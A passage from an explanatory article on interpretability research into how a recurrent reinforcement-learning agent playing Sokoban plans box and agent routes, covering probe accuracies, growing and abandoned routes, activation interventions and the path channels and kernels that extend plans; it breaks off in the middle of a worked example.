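```

An arrow on the right shows which way the agent will be moving when it next steps onto that square. All four arrows on the left also appear on the right, because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square in the same direction. The two extra arrows show the agent's walk around the box. The labels change during play. For example, after the first push, no box will leave the box's starting square again, so the label there becomes NEVER.

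The network seems to store routes in much the same form. Bush and colleagues also tried the reverse labels, which record how the agent leaves a square and how a box arrives on one. Probes that read a single position scored moderately lower on the reversed agent label and slightly lower on the reversed box label.

### How well the probes read the labels

Bush and colleagues trained a 1x1 probe, which reads a single position and has 160 parameters, and a 3x3 probe, which also reads the eight surrounding positions and has 1,440 parameters. They trained separate probes for each layer, using the cell state after the last tick of each step. They trained on about 107,000 moves from 3,000 episodes and tested on about 26,000 moves from 1,000 episodes on other unfiltered levels. The baseline probes read the same one or nine squares of the raw board.

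Simple accuracy would be misleading here because most squares never see a push. The 1x1 baseline for boxes answers NEVER almost everywhere, and 93% of those answers are right, but it never answers UP, DOWN or LEFT at all. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For a single label, precision P is the share of the probe's answers with that label that are correct, and recall R is the share of squares with that label that the probe finds. Then

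F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro F1 is the average over the five labels, which gives UP as much weight as NEVER. The 1x1 baseline for boxes scores 0.96 on NEVER, 0.31 on RIGHT and zero on the other three, so its macro F1 is only 0.25. The probes on the activations do far better:

| Label and probe size | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction, 1x1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
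| Agent approach direction, 3x3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction, 1x1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction, 3x3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Widening the window to include neighbouring squares roughly doubles the baseline's score but adds at most about 0.08 to the other probes' scores. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores a square's direction at the matching position of the grid. The evidence is most convincing for boxes in layer 2, where the neighbours add almost nothing. They help more in layer 1, perhaps because a missing direction can be predicted from the directions on either side.

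Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a timed list of moves, such as "left in three steps". They used probes with 10,240 parameters, which read a layer's whole cell state, to predict the agent's move from one to ten steps ahead. These did only somewhat better than probes on the raw board. Judging by linear probes, the plan is a map of move directions across the board that doesn't record when each move will happen.

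Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on the FAR.AI agent at about the same time. Their probes took as input 192 numbers per square, made up of the cell and hidden states of all three layers. They trained and tested the probes on hard levels and left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. The F1 score was 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions, and the box probe predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

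These scores are lower than most of those in the table, but the levels were harder. The agent label may also differ. Taufeeque and colleagues describe it as the direction in which the agent leaves a square, the version that was harder to decode with probes in the Bush agent. They also write that Bush and colleagues evaluated their probes on "toy-levels". Bush and colleagues used such levels for the pictures of growing routes, but the scores in the table come from ordinary Boxoban levels.

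Box routes are easier to decode than the agent's path in both networks. Bush and colleagues looked at decoded plans on whole boards and found that most mistakes were in the agent's path, usually where the agent walks without pushing anything. They suspect that the network plans the box routes first and then adds the walking.

A high score could also come from other information in the activations that correlates with push direction, such as which sides of a square have walls and which way the nearest target lies. The raw board is a weak control for this, since almost any useful processing of the board would score higher than it.

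### Routes that grow

To see how plans form, Bush and colleagues applied the 1x1 probes at successive moments and drew the decoded box arrows on the board. They built levels by hand in which the routes would be easy to tell apart, and they show five examples each of forward, backward and parallel growth. Two of each five show every tick of the first two steps, six ticks in all. The other three show only the last tick of each of the first six steps. (The main text of the study swaps the forward and backward examples in its opening figure. The captions have them the right way round.)

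In one of the forward examples, decoded from layer 3, the route starts at the box nearest the centre of the board. Over the six ticks, it extends from its far end towards the target at the lower right. This doesn't require any arrows to spread from the target.

Backward growth adds arrows at the start of a route. The arrows still point towards the target, and each new one goes on a square from which a push would move the box into the existing segment. In an example from layer 3, a route ending at the lower-right target extends back to the lower-right box between the first and fifth ticks. The agent moves after every third tick, so this route is complete before the second move.

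In an example from layer 2, the routes to the two uppermost targets both get longer at the third tick. This rules out a search that extends one route at a time, but a convolutional network could extend both at once by either parallel search or constraint propagation.

Two of the five forward examples end with one segment joining another. In the first, the box is at the bottom right and the target at the top right. One segment grows backward from the target, and another grows forward from the box until the two connect. The sketch below shows the pattern on an invented route, without the walls or the rest of the board:

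```
early         later         joined

. . > T       . > > T       > > > T
. . . .       . . . .       ^ . . .
. . . .       ^ . . .       ^ . . .
^ . . .       ^ . . .       ^ . . .
```

Bush and colleagues decoded the real example from layer 1 and showed it once per step. Three ticks pass between pictures, so the pictures cannot show what happened at the tick when the segments met. If the network had a separate test for whether segments have met, the test would have taken effect at that tick, perhaps by strengthening the whole route at once. The example establishes that two segments can become one route, but not how they join.

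Five examples show that a pattern occurs but give little idea of how common it is. Bush and colleagues do not count how many routes grow from the box, from the target or from both, and they chose the levels for clear pictures. In their later paper on the network's weights, Taufeeque and colleagues call these probes' evidence for bidirectional search qualitative. Researchers could fairly easily make this count on ordinary levels by recording the tick at which each arrow of a finished route first appears.

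The pictures may also make growth look more abrupt than it is. They show only the label with the highest probe score, so an arrow appears suddenly even if the underlying activation has been rising for several ticks. A segment could therefore be spreading beyond its last visible arrow.

Taufeeque and colleagues found some numerical evidence that routes get longer. In the FAR.AI agent, the number of squares with a decoded box direction rises during thinking steps. This count includes isolated arrows as well as arrows linked to a box, so it confirms that plans grow but not that they grow from both ends.

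The decoded plans also become more accurate. Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps in 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after each of the 15 extra ticks. Macro F1 rose over these ticks for both labels in all three layers. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* argues that there would be no reason to expect this improvement if the agent merely looked up remembered sequences of moves.

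The arrows' improving predictions of the agent's later behaviour show that the stored routes settle towards what the agent will do, though not necessarily towards a better plan. An arrow that predicts a fatal push counts as correct if the agent makes that push. However, the agent also solves more levels after thinking steps, so many of the routes are probably getting better too.

### Routes that the network abandons

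Some decoded routes disappear and others replace them. Bush and colleagues treat this as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans, and write that it "realizes" a route will fail. The probes show only that the arrows change, so how well an example supports this interpretation depends on what information the change would require.

One example is the hand-built level in which a box pushed down into a corridor stops the agent from getting behind it. At the first tick, the probe on layer 2 decodes the route through the corridor for the upper-left box. This route would also cut the agent off from another box and target. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that avoids the corridor replaces it.

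The network must therefore have some information about where the agent can walk. This information could come from a search over whole positions or from a signal that spreads along the agent's own path. The order in which the arrows vanish could help show which, but Bush and colleagues describe only the overall change of route and don't analyse that order.

In another example, the routes decoded during the first three ticks lead both the upper-left and lower-left boxes to the leftmost target. The upper-left box can't reach any other target, so the level becomes unsolvable if the lower-left box takes this one. During the fourth and fifth ticks, the lower-left box's route changes to one of the top-right targets, while the upper-left box keeps its route.

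Bush and colleagues infer that the network has learned that each target can hold only one box. The three ticks of conflict are evidence against a search over whole positions and are consistent with a search that routes each box separately. But constraint propagation also resolves conflicts like this one. When a variable has only one possible value left and no other variable may share that value, constraint propagation removes it from all the others.

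In a related example, the decoded plan for the first two steps takes the lower-left box to one of the lower-right targets, which creates a conflict. The box then connects instead to a route already built for the top-left target. The network can evidently keep a piece of route that is not yet part of a box's plan and use it later, so backward growth is useful even if the two ends don't meet at first.

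The agent's own path can change in the same way. Bush and colleagues built levels with a trap like the one described earlier, where putting the near box on its target blocks the corridor to the far box. The agent needed no thinking steps to solve half the levels with a corridor of length 2, but needed three to solve half of those with length 14. In five of the longest levels, the decoded path initially has the agent push the near box straight onto its target. During the thinking steps, another piece of the path grows backward from the far box to the mouth of the corridor. When it reaches the target there, which the agent must now step onto, the first move changes and the agent pushes the near box out of the way. The agent failed all five levels without thinking steps and solved all five with five thinking steps.

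This is perhaps the best illustration of how distant information can change a decision. The conflict arises at a single square when the growing path reaches it, so the network doesn't need to compare two finished plans. A search working backward from the far box would produce the same pictures.

Revised routes also occur on standard levels. Taufeeque and colleagues show an example in which the box probe first predicts that a box will move down and right, but later predicts a different route, which the agent follows. They looked for evidence that the FAR.AI agent stores several plans at once, or a value for each plan, and found none. They have low confidence in this negative result because a network could store them in a form their probes missed.

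### Unfamiliar levels

Bush and colleagues also changed the levels in ways the agent never saw in training. A plan based on remembered situations should fail in such levels, while a general procedure for linking boxes to targets should still work. They show five examples of each change.

In levels with no agent on the board, the probes still decoded routes from boxes to targets. The network can therefore start a box's route without the agent's location, which a search over whole positions would need. In some of these levels, all the decoded routes had disappeared after many steps. Bush and colleagues have no explanation for this. A search that stored its result would keep the route, so the network may have to keep renewing its routes to preserve them, and may do so less reliably when nothing on the board moves.

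Extra boxes caused less trouble. In levels with five or six, the decoded plans still linked the boxes to targets.

Bush and colleagues also added a wall after the first step to block the route the agent was about to use. A new route formed in all five examples. In one, the original route led straight down to the target, and the replacement went right, down, left and then up.

Removing a wall to open a shorter route made the decoded plan switch to that route in three levels but not in the other two, at least for the six steps shown. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop working on them.

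Constraint propagation offers a simpler explanation for the difference between adding and removing walls. A new wall on the route breaks a rule, so the squares around it have to change, whereas the old route remains consistent when a wall is removed. This doesn't explain why the route changed in the three successes, but timing may be part of the reason. The wall disappeared after the first or second step in the successes and after the second or third in the failures, so some of the routes that changed may not have settled yet. With only five levels, this is a guess, but removing the same wall at different ticks would test it easily.

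### Training and other networks

The probes can also show when these plans appear during training. Bush and colleagues saved 50 copies of the network over the first 50 million transitions and trained new probes for each one. The scores rose mostly early in this period and ended somewhat below those of the finished agent. The early copies are a better control than the raw board because they have the same architecture as the finished agent and play the same kinds of levels.

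Probe scores correlated with the benefit of thinking steps in every layer, but possibly just because a weak player behaves erratically and is harder to predict. Bush and colleagues therefore also measured how much each copy's decoded plan improved between the first and fifteenth extra ticks. Copies whose plans improved more tended to gain more levels. This links the benefit more closely to changes in the plan during the extra time, though general progress in training could still cause both.

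To see whether the results depend on the DRC(3,3) design, the researchers trained two other DRCs for 100 million transitions. Both apply nine layer updates per step, as DRC(3,3) does, but arrange them differently.

| | DRC(1,9) | DRC(9,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen levels solved | 84.9% | 94.2% |
| Extra medium levels solved with five thinking steps | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| Where probes read box directions well | its only layer | layers 6 to 8 |
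| Where probes read agent directions well | its only layer | layers 8 and 9 |

Decoded plans became more accurate during thinking steps in both networks. DRC(9,1) has only one tick per step, so plans can develop from step to step without repeated ticks. DRC(1,9)'s plans improved over 45 extra ticks, but it solved hardly any more levels, so a more accurate decoded plan does not guarantee much better play.

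Bush and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a feedforward network that passes the board through a series of blocks, 24 in this case. It keeps no memory between moves, so it had to rebuild any plan at every move. The accuracy of the 1x1 probes peaked at about the tenth layer for box directions and about the sixteenth for agent directions, and declined after each peak. This fits the idea that the network works out the box routes first and the agent's path afterwards.

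They decoded the ResNet's plans at the first step of four levels. By the tenth layer, the plan was correct in two of them. In one of those two, the routes appeared to grow forward from the lower-left boxes and backward from the upper-right targets. Two boxes also started with the same target, and one later switched to another. Four levels are too few to tell whether these examples are typical. If they are, training must have produced similar rules for extending plans in several layers separately, because a ResNet's layers do not share weights.

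The last test used a different game, Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on 13x13 mazes and probed for the agent approach direction, but found little sign of it. After some experimentation, they had more success with labels that covered only the next 16 steps. A 1x1 probe could read whether the agent would visit a square in that time, but a 3x3 probe was much better than a 1x1 probe at reading the direction of the visit. They were unsure whether the network stores only the visits or spreads the directions over neighbouring positions.

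The decoded paths were connected, and they developed over time. They often led to a power pill, which lets the agent eat ghosts for a while, or to a ghost it could eat. Large parts of a path could change at once, which was less common in Sokoban. Because Bush and colleagues found the 16-step labels by trial and error, the evidence is weaker than in Sokoban, where they had chosen the labels in advance. They do not report any paths in Mini PacMan that grow backward from a goal.

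## Interventions on activations: changing the plan to change behaviour

To test whether the decoded routes guide the agent, Bush and colleagues edited them and watched what the agent did for the rest of the episode. Most tests used hand-built levels that the agent can solve by either a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route, and an intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long one.

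### Adding a label to a square

The full version of Bush and colleagues' additive edit has a strength factor α, which multiplies the 1x1 probe's vector *w(k)* for the new label *k*:

g ← g + α w(k)

This raises the probe's score for label *k* by α‖w(k)‖². The score for any other label *j* changes by α w(j)·w(k), which may be small, so an arrow already on the square can remain and compete with the new one. The FAR.AI group's edit avoids this by setting the competing scores to zero.

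The network also changes the added vector afterwards, because each tick multiplies the old cell state by the grid *f*. If *f* stayed at 0.9, about 73% of the vector would remain after the three ticks of a step, and adding it again at every step would build it up to about 3.7 times its original size. In practice *f* varies from square to square and reacts to the change, but the calculation shows why the strength must be chosen carefully. Bush and colleagues used α = 1 in their main experiments and found in further runs that success dropped when α was too low or too high. They suggest that a weak addition hardly changes the stored label, while a strong one produces activations unlike any that occurred in training.

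### A short way and a long way

In an Agent-Shortcut level, all the boxes and targets are in one region, and the agent can reach it by two paths. The sketch below is a simplified version with one box. On the right, *x* marks an added NEVER and the arrow marks an added DOWN, both from the probe for the agent approach direction.

```
level            added labels

#########        #########
#A......#        #Axxx...#
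#.###...#        #v###...#
#.###.BT#        #.###.BT#
#.###...#        #.###...#
#.......#        #.......#
#########        #########
```

The agent has to reach the square to the left of the box. The top path takes six moves and the bottom path takes ten. The NEVER marks discourage the agent from stepping onto the top path, and the arrow encourages it to step down onto the first square of the bottom path. The other nine squares of the bottom path get no label, so the network has to supply those moves itself.

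Box-Shortcut levels apply the same idea to a box. Three of the four boxes start next to targets, and the fourth can reach its target by a short or a long route. The labels now come from the probe for the box push direction:

```
level          added labels   long route

#######        #######        #######
#A....#        #A....#        #A....#
#.B...#        #.>...#        #.>v..#
#.....#        #.x...#        #..v..#
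#.....#        #.x...#        #..v..#
#.T...#        #.T...#        #.T<..#
#######        #######        #######
```

Three pushes down would put this box on its target. The intervention marks the two squares below the box as NEVER and puts a RIGHT arrow on the box's own square. The longer route that starts with this push right takes five pushes, and the network has to plan the last four.

Bush and colleagues added the NEVER marks at every step of the episode, but stopped adding the arrow once the agent had stepped onto its square or pushed the box off it. After that, the intervention no longer directed the agent along the long route, though the short route stayed marked NEVER.

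### Success by layer

Each type had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs into eight orientations. Each design therefore tests all four direction vectors, but the sample contains only 25 different problems. Bush and colleagues repeated the interventions with five trained probes and with five randomly initialised probes whose vectors they scaled to a similar size. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent solved the long way, with the standard deviation over the five probes.

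| Edited layer | Agent-Shortcut, trained | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, trained | Box-Shortcut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained probes steer the agent's walk almost every time and the box's route in most levels. The small standard deviations across the five probes are little evidence of how well the result would generalize to new levels, because probes trained on the same data end up with nearly the same vectors.

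The random probes did better than one might expect. In Agent-Shortcut levels, their success rates were low on average but varied so widely that at least one random probe in each layer must have succeeded in more than half of the levels. This is likely because the levels offer only two ways to finish, so any strong disturbance along the short path might push the agent onto the long one. With only five random probes, the clearest result is therefore the one for boxes in layer 3, where the trained probes succeeded in 80.6% of levels and the random ones almost never did. The result for boxes in layer 1 is much weaker. Testing more random probes would be an easy way to make the other comparisons more reliable.

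The 1x1 probes read box directions most accurately in layer 2, but interventions to change those directions work best in layer 3. Bush and colleagues found the same mismatch in other networks they trained. In DRC(9,1), Box-Shortcut interventions worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although probes were somewhat more accurate in layer 8. They suggest that this network stores its box routes in several layers but revises them in only one. In the ResNet, both types of intervention worked very well in the first layer, although the probes scored best in much later layers. An edit in the first layer may have more influence because all the later layers build on it. Both networks needed probe vectors four times as large as those used in DRC(3,3). In DRC(1,9), which has a single layer, Agent-Shortcut interventions were very successful and Box-Shortcut interventions somewhat less so, though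 still well above the random baseline.

Testing an intervention over a whole episode is more demanding than checking a single move. Taufeeque and colleagues, who edited path channels in the FAR.AI agent, counted an edit as a success if it changed the next move. An edit could meet that criterion even if the agent then returned to its original plan.

Bush and colleagues also decoded the plan during some of the interventions. After four steps, the layer 3 probe decoded a complete or nearly complete long route in place of the short one. The labels on the edited squares are not evidence that the network changed its plan, because the researchers had added the probe's own vectors to the same layer. But the probe also decoded new arrows on squares they had not edited, so the network had extended the added arrow into a route.

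### Leaving out the NEVER marks

The NEVER marks might block the short route, so that the network finds the long one as it would in any level with a blocked corridor. Or the single arrow might start a new route that the network follows even when the short one is open. Bush and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments without the NEVER marks. They also varied the number of arrows, from none to three on successive squares of the long route.

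Leaving out the NEVER marks made the interventions less successful in both types of level, but the drop was much larger in Agent-Shortcut levels. Extra arrows helped when α was low and hurt when it was high, presumably because each one adds to the total disturbance.

Bush and colleagues infer that the network plans the agent's path and the boxes' routes by different mechanisms. They think the path depends more on avoiding squares labelled NEVER, while box routes depend more on extending arrows. This would fit their earlier suggestion that the network plans the box routes first and then adds the agent's path. If the network adds the path late, along whatever route is open, a single arrow would have little effect on it.

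The levels themselves might also explain the difference, because a single push can commit the agent to a route in a way that a single step cannot, even if one mechanism plans both. In the Agent-Shortcut sketch, suppose the agent follows the arrow and steps down one square. The researchers then stop adding the arrow. From its new square, the agent needs nine more moves along the long path but only seven if it turns round and takes the short one, so a good planner should turn round. In the Box-Shortcut sketch, after one push to the right, carrying on along the long route takes eight moves. Pushing the box back to the left and then down would take ten, because the agent would first have to walk round to the other side of the box.

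One could separate the two explanations by continuing to add the arrow after the agent has passed it, or by placing arrows further along the path as the agent walks. If the agent still took the short path, Bush and colleagues' account would look more plausible. One could also use Agent-Shortcut levels in which the long path is the better choice after one step.

### Cutoff levels

All of these interventions make the agent play worse. An agent might take a longer way because the edit damaged its planning, so Bush and colleagues also tried to make the agent solve levels that it normally fails. They used a variant of the corridor trap described earlier, in which pushing the near box onto its target shuts the agent out of the corridor. In these Cutoff levels the agent starts with one empty square between itself and the near box:

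```
##########
#...######
#A.BT..BT#
#...######
#...######
##########
```

To solve this level, the agent has to walk round and push the near box down, out of the way. It can then go down the corridor, push the far box onto its target and come back. Finally, it pushes the near box up again and then right, onto the target at the entrance.

The Cutoff experiment again used 200 levels, consisting of 25 designs in eight orientations each, with corridors of various lengths. The agent solved none of them without thinking steps, but solved the vast majority when given enough. In the longest corridor levels studied earlier, the decoded plans changed when a path growing backward from the far box reached the target at the entrance. The experiment tests whether this is why thinking steps help by putting the last arrow of that path in place from the start. If it is, the agent should no longer need the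 thinking steps.

Bush and colleagues tried three interventions. In the sketch, the "Agent-Only" intervention adds a RIGHT agent arrow on the target at the corridor entrance, where a completed backward segment would have put one. The "Box-Only" intervention adds a DOWN arrow on the near box's square, which gives the network the answer directly. The third adds both arrows.

```
Agent-Only       Box-Only

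##########       ##########
#...######       #...######
#A.B>..BT#       #A.vT..BT#
#...######       #...######
#...######       #...######
##########       ##########
```

They added the arrows at every tick, not just at every step, and stopped as soon as the agent moved the near box. Since the agent needs one move to reach the box, the network has six ticks before it can make the push that makes the level unsolvable. They counted any solved level as a success, because the agent solved none without the intervention.

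Both kinds of arrow let the agent solve levels that it would otherwise have failed, though success depended heavily on the layer. The Agent-Only result is more interesting because the added arrow marks only that the agent will step onto the target on its way into the corridor, and doesn't specify a move for the near box. The network still had to turn this into a push in another direction and then complete the level.

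At the start of the episode, the arrow does not need a decoded path connecting it to the far box, several squares away. If the network changed the first push only after checking that a continuous path led from the entrance to the far box, a single arrow should not be enough. A simpler explanation is a local rule in which an arrow that takes the agent onto a target weakens a neighbouring arrow that would push a box there permanently. However, the network could still have checked for a continuous path, because it could have filled in the rest of the path during the six ticks. Varying the corridor's length would help to distinguish these explanations. If the arrow worked as well in a corridor of 14 squares as in one of two, the network could hardly have filled in the whole path in time.

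### A conflict check between layers 2 and 3

Of the two single-arrow interventions, Agent-Only was highly successful in layer 2, while Box-Only did no better there than random vectors. In layer 3, Box-Only was much more successful than Agent-Only.

Bush and colleagues suggest from this pattern that the network detects conflicts between the agent's path and a planned push somewhere in layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3, and that layer 3 then revises the box's route. An agent arrow added in layer 2 would arrive in time for this check and trigger the revision, while the same arrow added in layer 3 would arrive too late. A box arrow added in layer 3 would change the route directly, but one added in layer 2 would be overwritten when layer 3 computes the route itself.

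The suggestion is plausible, but the only evidence for it is success rates on one set of levels. Layer 3 also feeds back into layer 1 at the next tick, so an agent arrow in layer 3 should have had another chance to reach the check. Layer 3 may not pass the arrow down in a form that layer 2 can use, but nobody has shown this.

The failure of box arrows in layer 2 is also hard to reconcile with the Box-Shortcut result, where edits to the same layer succeeded in 72.7% of levels. The Box-Shortcut edits included NEVER marks, which the Cutoff edits lacked. In a Cutoff level, the arrow also has to steer the network away from a push that earns a point at once. So the box labels in layer 2 influence behaviour, but one arrow there may be too weak to overcome a strong preference for another push.

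Inhibition between an agent arrow and a box arrow on adjacent squares would give the same success rates, so "conflict detection" need not involve a separate operation that compares two plans. To test for the proposed check, one could add the agent arrow in layer 2 and decode the near box's arrow in all three layers after every tick. If the proposal is right, the box's arrow should change first in layer 3. One could then restore the old box arrow in layer 3 and see whether the agent makes the fatal push again.

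### What an extended arrow can show

The interventions make it very likely that the stored routes guide the agent. The agent follows edited routes for whole episodes, box edits in layer 3 work only with the right vectors, and a single arrow can replace thinking time. The network will also continue a route from an arrow that its own planning did not produce.

They are much less informative about how two segments become one route. If the network had only a rule that an arrow must lead into a target or another arrow, a RIGHT arrow on the box's square would require an arrow on the next square, and so on until the route reached the target. A forward search would also extend the route to the target if the edit made it treat RIGHT as the box's first push. In either case, a backward segment could grow from the target at the same time, and the pictures taken after four steps (12 ticks) would show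 only the finished route.

The NEVER marks also make it easier for the forward and backward segments to join. In the Box-Shortcut sketch, the short route enters the target from above and the long route enters it from the right. A backward segment growing from the target could start along either route, but a NEVER mark on the square above the target suppresses the short route's segment. The forward segment from the box can then join only the long route's segment.

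This makes the Box-Shortcut runs without NEVER marks more relevant to the joining step than the main experiment. In those runs, both backward segments can form, and the one that leads straight up to the box is shorter. If the agent still takes the long route, the network must have dropped or redirected the shorter segment. Decoding the arrows at every tick would show how. If the arrows changed one by one, starting next to the box, that would suggest local rules. If the whole segment vanished in one tick and a complete alternative replaced it, a comparison of routes would be more likely.

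The same kind of edit could also test the meeting square more directly. One could let a forward and a backward segment grow until a single square separates them, add NEVER to that square, and see whether both segments remain in place but unused, or lose their arrows from the gap outward.

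## Weights: how a route is started and extended from both ends

In the Box-Shortcut levels, Bush and colleagues put a single RIGHT arrow on a box and the network supplied the rest of the route. Some rule in the network's weights must therefore turn an arrow on one square into an arrow on the next. The weights are the same for every level, so this rule would also explain routes that nobody has decoded.

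Taufeeque and colleagues looked in the FAR.AI network's weights for the mechanism that starts and extends routes. The network has about 1.3 million weights, roughly a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small, an early language model, but still far too many to read one by one. Several automated methods for simplifying a network or breaking it into parts, including network pruning and sparse autoencoders, did not work well on it. So they worked out what each channel represents, largely by inspection, and then studied the kernels that connect the channels.

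### Path channels

They first checked whether the network's cell state or hidden state matters more. When they replaced the cell state with its average value at the first tick of every step, the success rate dropped by 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the network solved no levels. So this network passes most of its information from step to step through the hidden state. Bush and colleagues probed and edited their agent's cell state, which conflicts less with this result than it seems to, because the two states look very similar in the FAR.AI network.

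The hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each layer. Taufeeque and colleagues sorted them into groups:

| Group | Channels | What a strong activation at a square means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box on this square will move in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined plan | 29 | A mixture of moves in several directions |
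| Next action | 8 | The agent is about to move in the channel's direction |
| Entities | 8 | There is a target here, or in some channels a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups add up to the 59 path channels. There are six box channels each for down and right, five for left and three for up.

Most channels are offset from the board, usually by one square, so the value for a square appears next to that square's position. Taufeeque and colleagues corrected for these shifts before interpreting the channels. Some channels also mark a move with a strongly negative value, which is possible because the grid *o* in this network ranges from −1 to 1.

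To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from 17 simple features. Five described the current board, such as the positions of empty targets, and twelve described future moves. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the activations, compared with 21% for predictions from the current board alone. For the agent channels, the averages were 51% and 13%. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because yes-or-no features cannot capture a route that builds up gradually or one that the network later rejects.

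The unlabelled channels probably hold some information about the plan as well, because adding future moves also raised the correlation for them, from 16% to 40%.

### Two boxes crossing one square

Taufeeque and colleagues call path channels short-term if they predict moves accurately up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term if they predict moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Seven of the 20 box channels are long-term, with at least one for each direction.

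A level with two crossing routes shows why the network needs both. Box 1 belongs on the target at the far right, box 2 belongs on the lower target, and both have to pass through the square marked *x*:

```
##########
#........#
#..2.....#
#A1x....T#
#........#
#..T.....#
##########
```

Suppose the agent takes box 1 to its target first. It pushes box 1 right, off *x*, on its second move. It then walks around to the square above box 2 and pushes that box down, off *x*, on its fourteenth move. At the start, the plan for *x* is therefore RIGHT now and DOWN later.

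The short-term channels cannot hold both moves, because the winner-takes-all mechanism would let RIGHT suppress DOWN, leaving a gap in the middle of box 2's route. The long-term channels are not subject to this mechanism, so one of them can hold DOWN until the agent needs it.

The network then has to move DOWN into a short-term channel at the right time. Taufeeque and colleagues traced this by averaging over many squares where a box moved right and a box later moved down. The long-term DOWN channel sent a signal to a short-term DOWN channel throughout. But while the short-term RIGHT channel was active, it kept the grid *j* low in the short-term DOWN channel. Since *j* multiplies whatever a layer adds to its cell state, the signal had almost no effect. Once the agent had pushed right, the RIGHT activation disappeared, *j* rose, and DOWN appeared in the short-term channel.

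The stored plan therefore includes some timing information, which Bush and colleagues did not find when they probed their agent for a timed list of moves. The timing is very coarse, though. If three boxes had to cross a square in three directions, the long-term channels would hold the second and third moves with no obvious sign of which comes first.

### Erasing and editing the channels

A label can describe a channel accurately even if the network doesn't use that channel. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore erased the information stored in different groups of channels and measured how much worse the agent did on medium levels.

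| Channels erased | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Path channels chosen at random | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The second row is the important control because erasing more channels should do more damage whatever they contain. When equal numbers were erased, losing path channels did about four times as much damage as losing the others. This comparison may slightly overstate the importance of the path channels, since the numbers only add up if the other 37 include the eight next-action channels. Erasing those should do little damage because the network computes the next action afresh at every step.

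The researchers also edited the path channels to change the agent's next move. They compared the results with their earlier edits along probe vectors, for which Taufeeque and colleagues had reported two scores:

| Edited plan | Path channels | Probes, best case | Probes, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.3% | 82.5% | 49.3% |
| Agent directions | 53.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The average counts every attempt to change a direction. Many attempts failed because the new direction would have pushed a box into a place it could not leave, such as against a wall with no target along it, and the agent seemed to resist such pushes. For the best-case score, the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing this kind of simple deadlock.

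The channel edits do only slightly better than the best-case scores for boxes, but much better for the agent. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the probe experiments used hard levels and the later work mostly used medium ones.

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to how probes learn. A linear probe gives weight to any channel that helps predict the label, including channels that only correlate with the plan. Adding the probe's vector changes all of these channels, including some unrelated to the choice of move, while editing only the path channels avoids this.

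That is plausible, but the shifted channels may also be part of the reason. The probes read all channels at a single position, where a shifted channel holds the value for a neighbouring square. A probe edit would therefore change the plan for the wrong square in those channels. Someone who edits a known channel can allow for the shift. Repeating the probe edits after lining up the channels would show how much this matters.

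None of these scores can be compared with the success rates of Bush and colleagues, such as the 80.6% for box routes in layer 3, because each test is harder than the other in one respect. Bush and colleagues used hand-built levels that always had a workable second route, but the agent had to finish the level by that route to count as a success. The FAR.AI group changed single moves on ordinary levels, where the new move often made no sense. In the probe experiments, the FAR.AI agent usually found a better plan and followed it once the researchers stopped editing, so many of the group's successes would have counted as failures under Bush and colleagues' criterion.

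### How a segment starts

Routes start with the encoder. The encoder has no nonlinear step, so Taufeeque and colleagues could combine its weights with those of a layer and see directly which parts of the picture activate each path channel.

In the kernels shown for box channels in the bottom layer, a box or the agent activates squares in the channel's direction, and a target activates squares in the opposite direction. For example, in a channel that represents pushes to the right, a box activates squares to its right, where a rightward route would begin, and a target activates squares to its left, where the route would end. These kernels reach a few squares, so a segment can be more than one square long from the first tick. Not every channel starts segments at both ends; one of the "right" channels responds only on the squares of the agent and the boxes.

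This accounts for the segments at targets that Bush and colleagues saw in their decoded plans, if their agent works in a similar way. A target in the picture is enough to create such a segment, even if no box can reach the target from that side, so the network does not have to search backward.

### Extending a segment in a straight line

The segments then grow through kernels that connect path channels to one another, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels. The most important are linear kernels, which copy activation from one square to the next within the same direction. Forward kernels copy it in the direction of the push, and backward kernels copy it the other way.

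A single row is enough to show how this works. Take the corridor from before, with the agent on square 1, a box on square 2 and the target on square 8. Let r(q) be the activation of a "push right" channel at square *q*. In a simplified version with invented weights, each update is

r(q) ← [0.5 r(q−1) + 0.5 r(q)] + [0.5 r(q) + 0.5 r(q+1)] + s(q)

with any result above 1 cut to 1. The first bracket is the forward kernel, which brings in activation from the square on the left. The second is the backward kernel, its mirror image, which brings in activation from the square on the right. The last term, s(q), is a stopping signal of −0.5 on squares 1 and 8 and zero elsewhere.

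The encoder has already activated the box's square and the square before the target. The first update gives

```
square         1     2     3     4     5     6     7     8
               A     B     .     .     .     .     .     T
start          0     1     0     0     0     0     1     0

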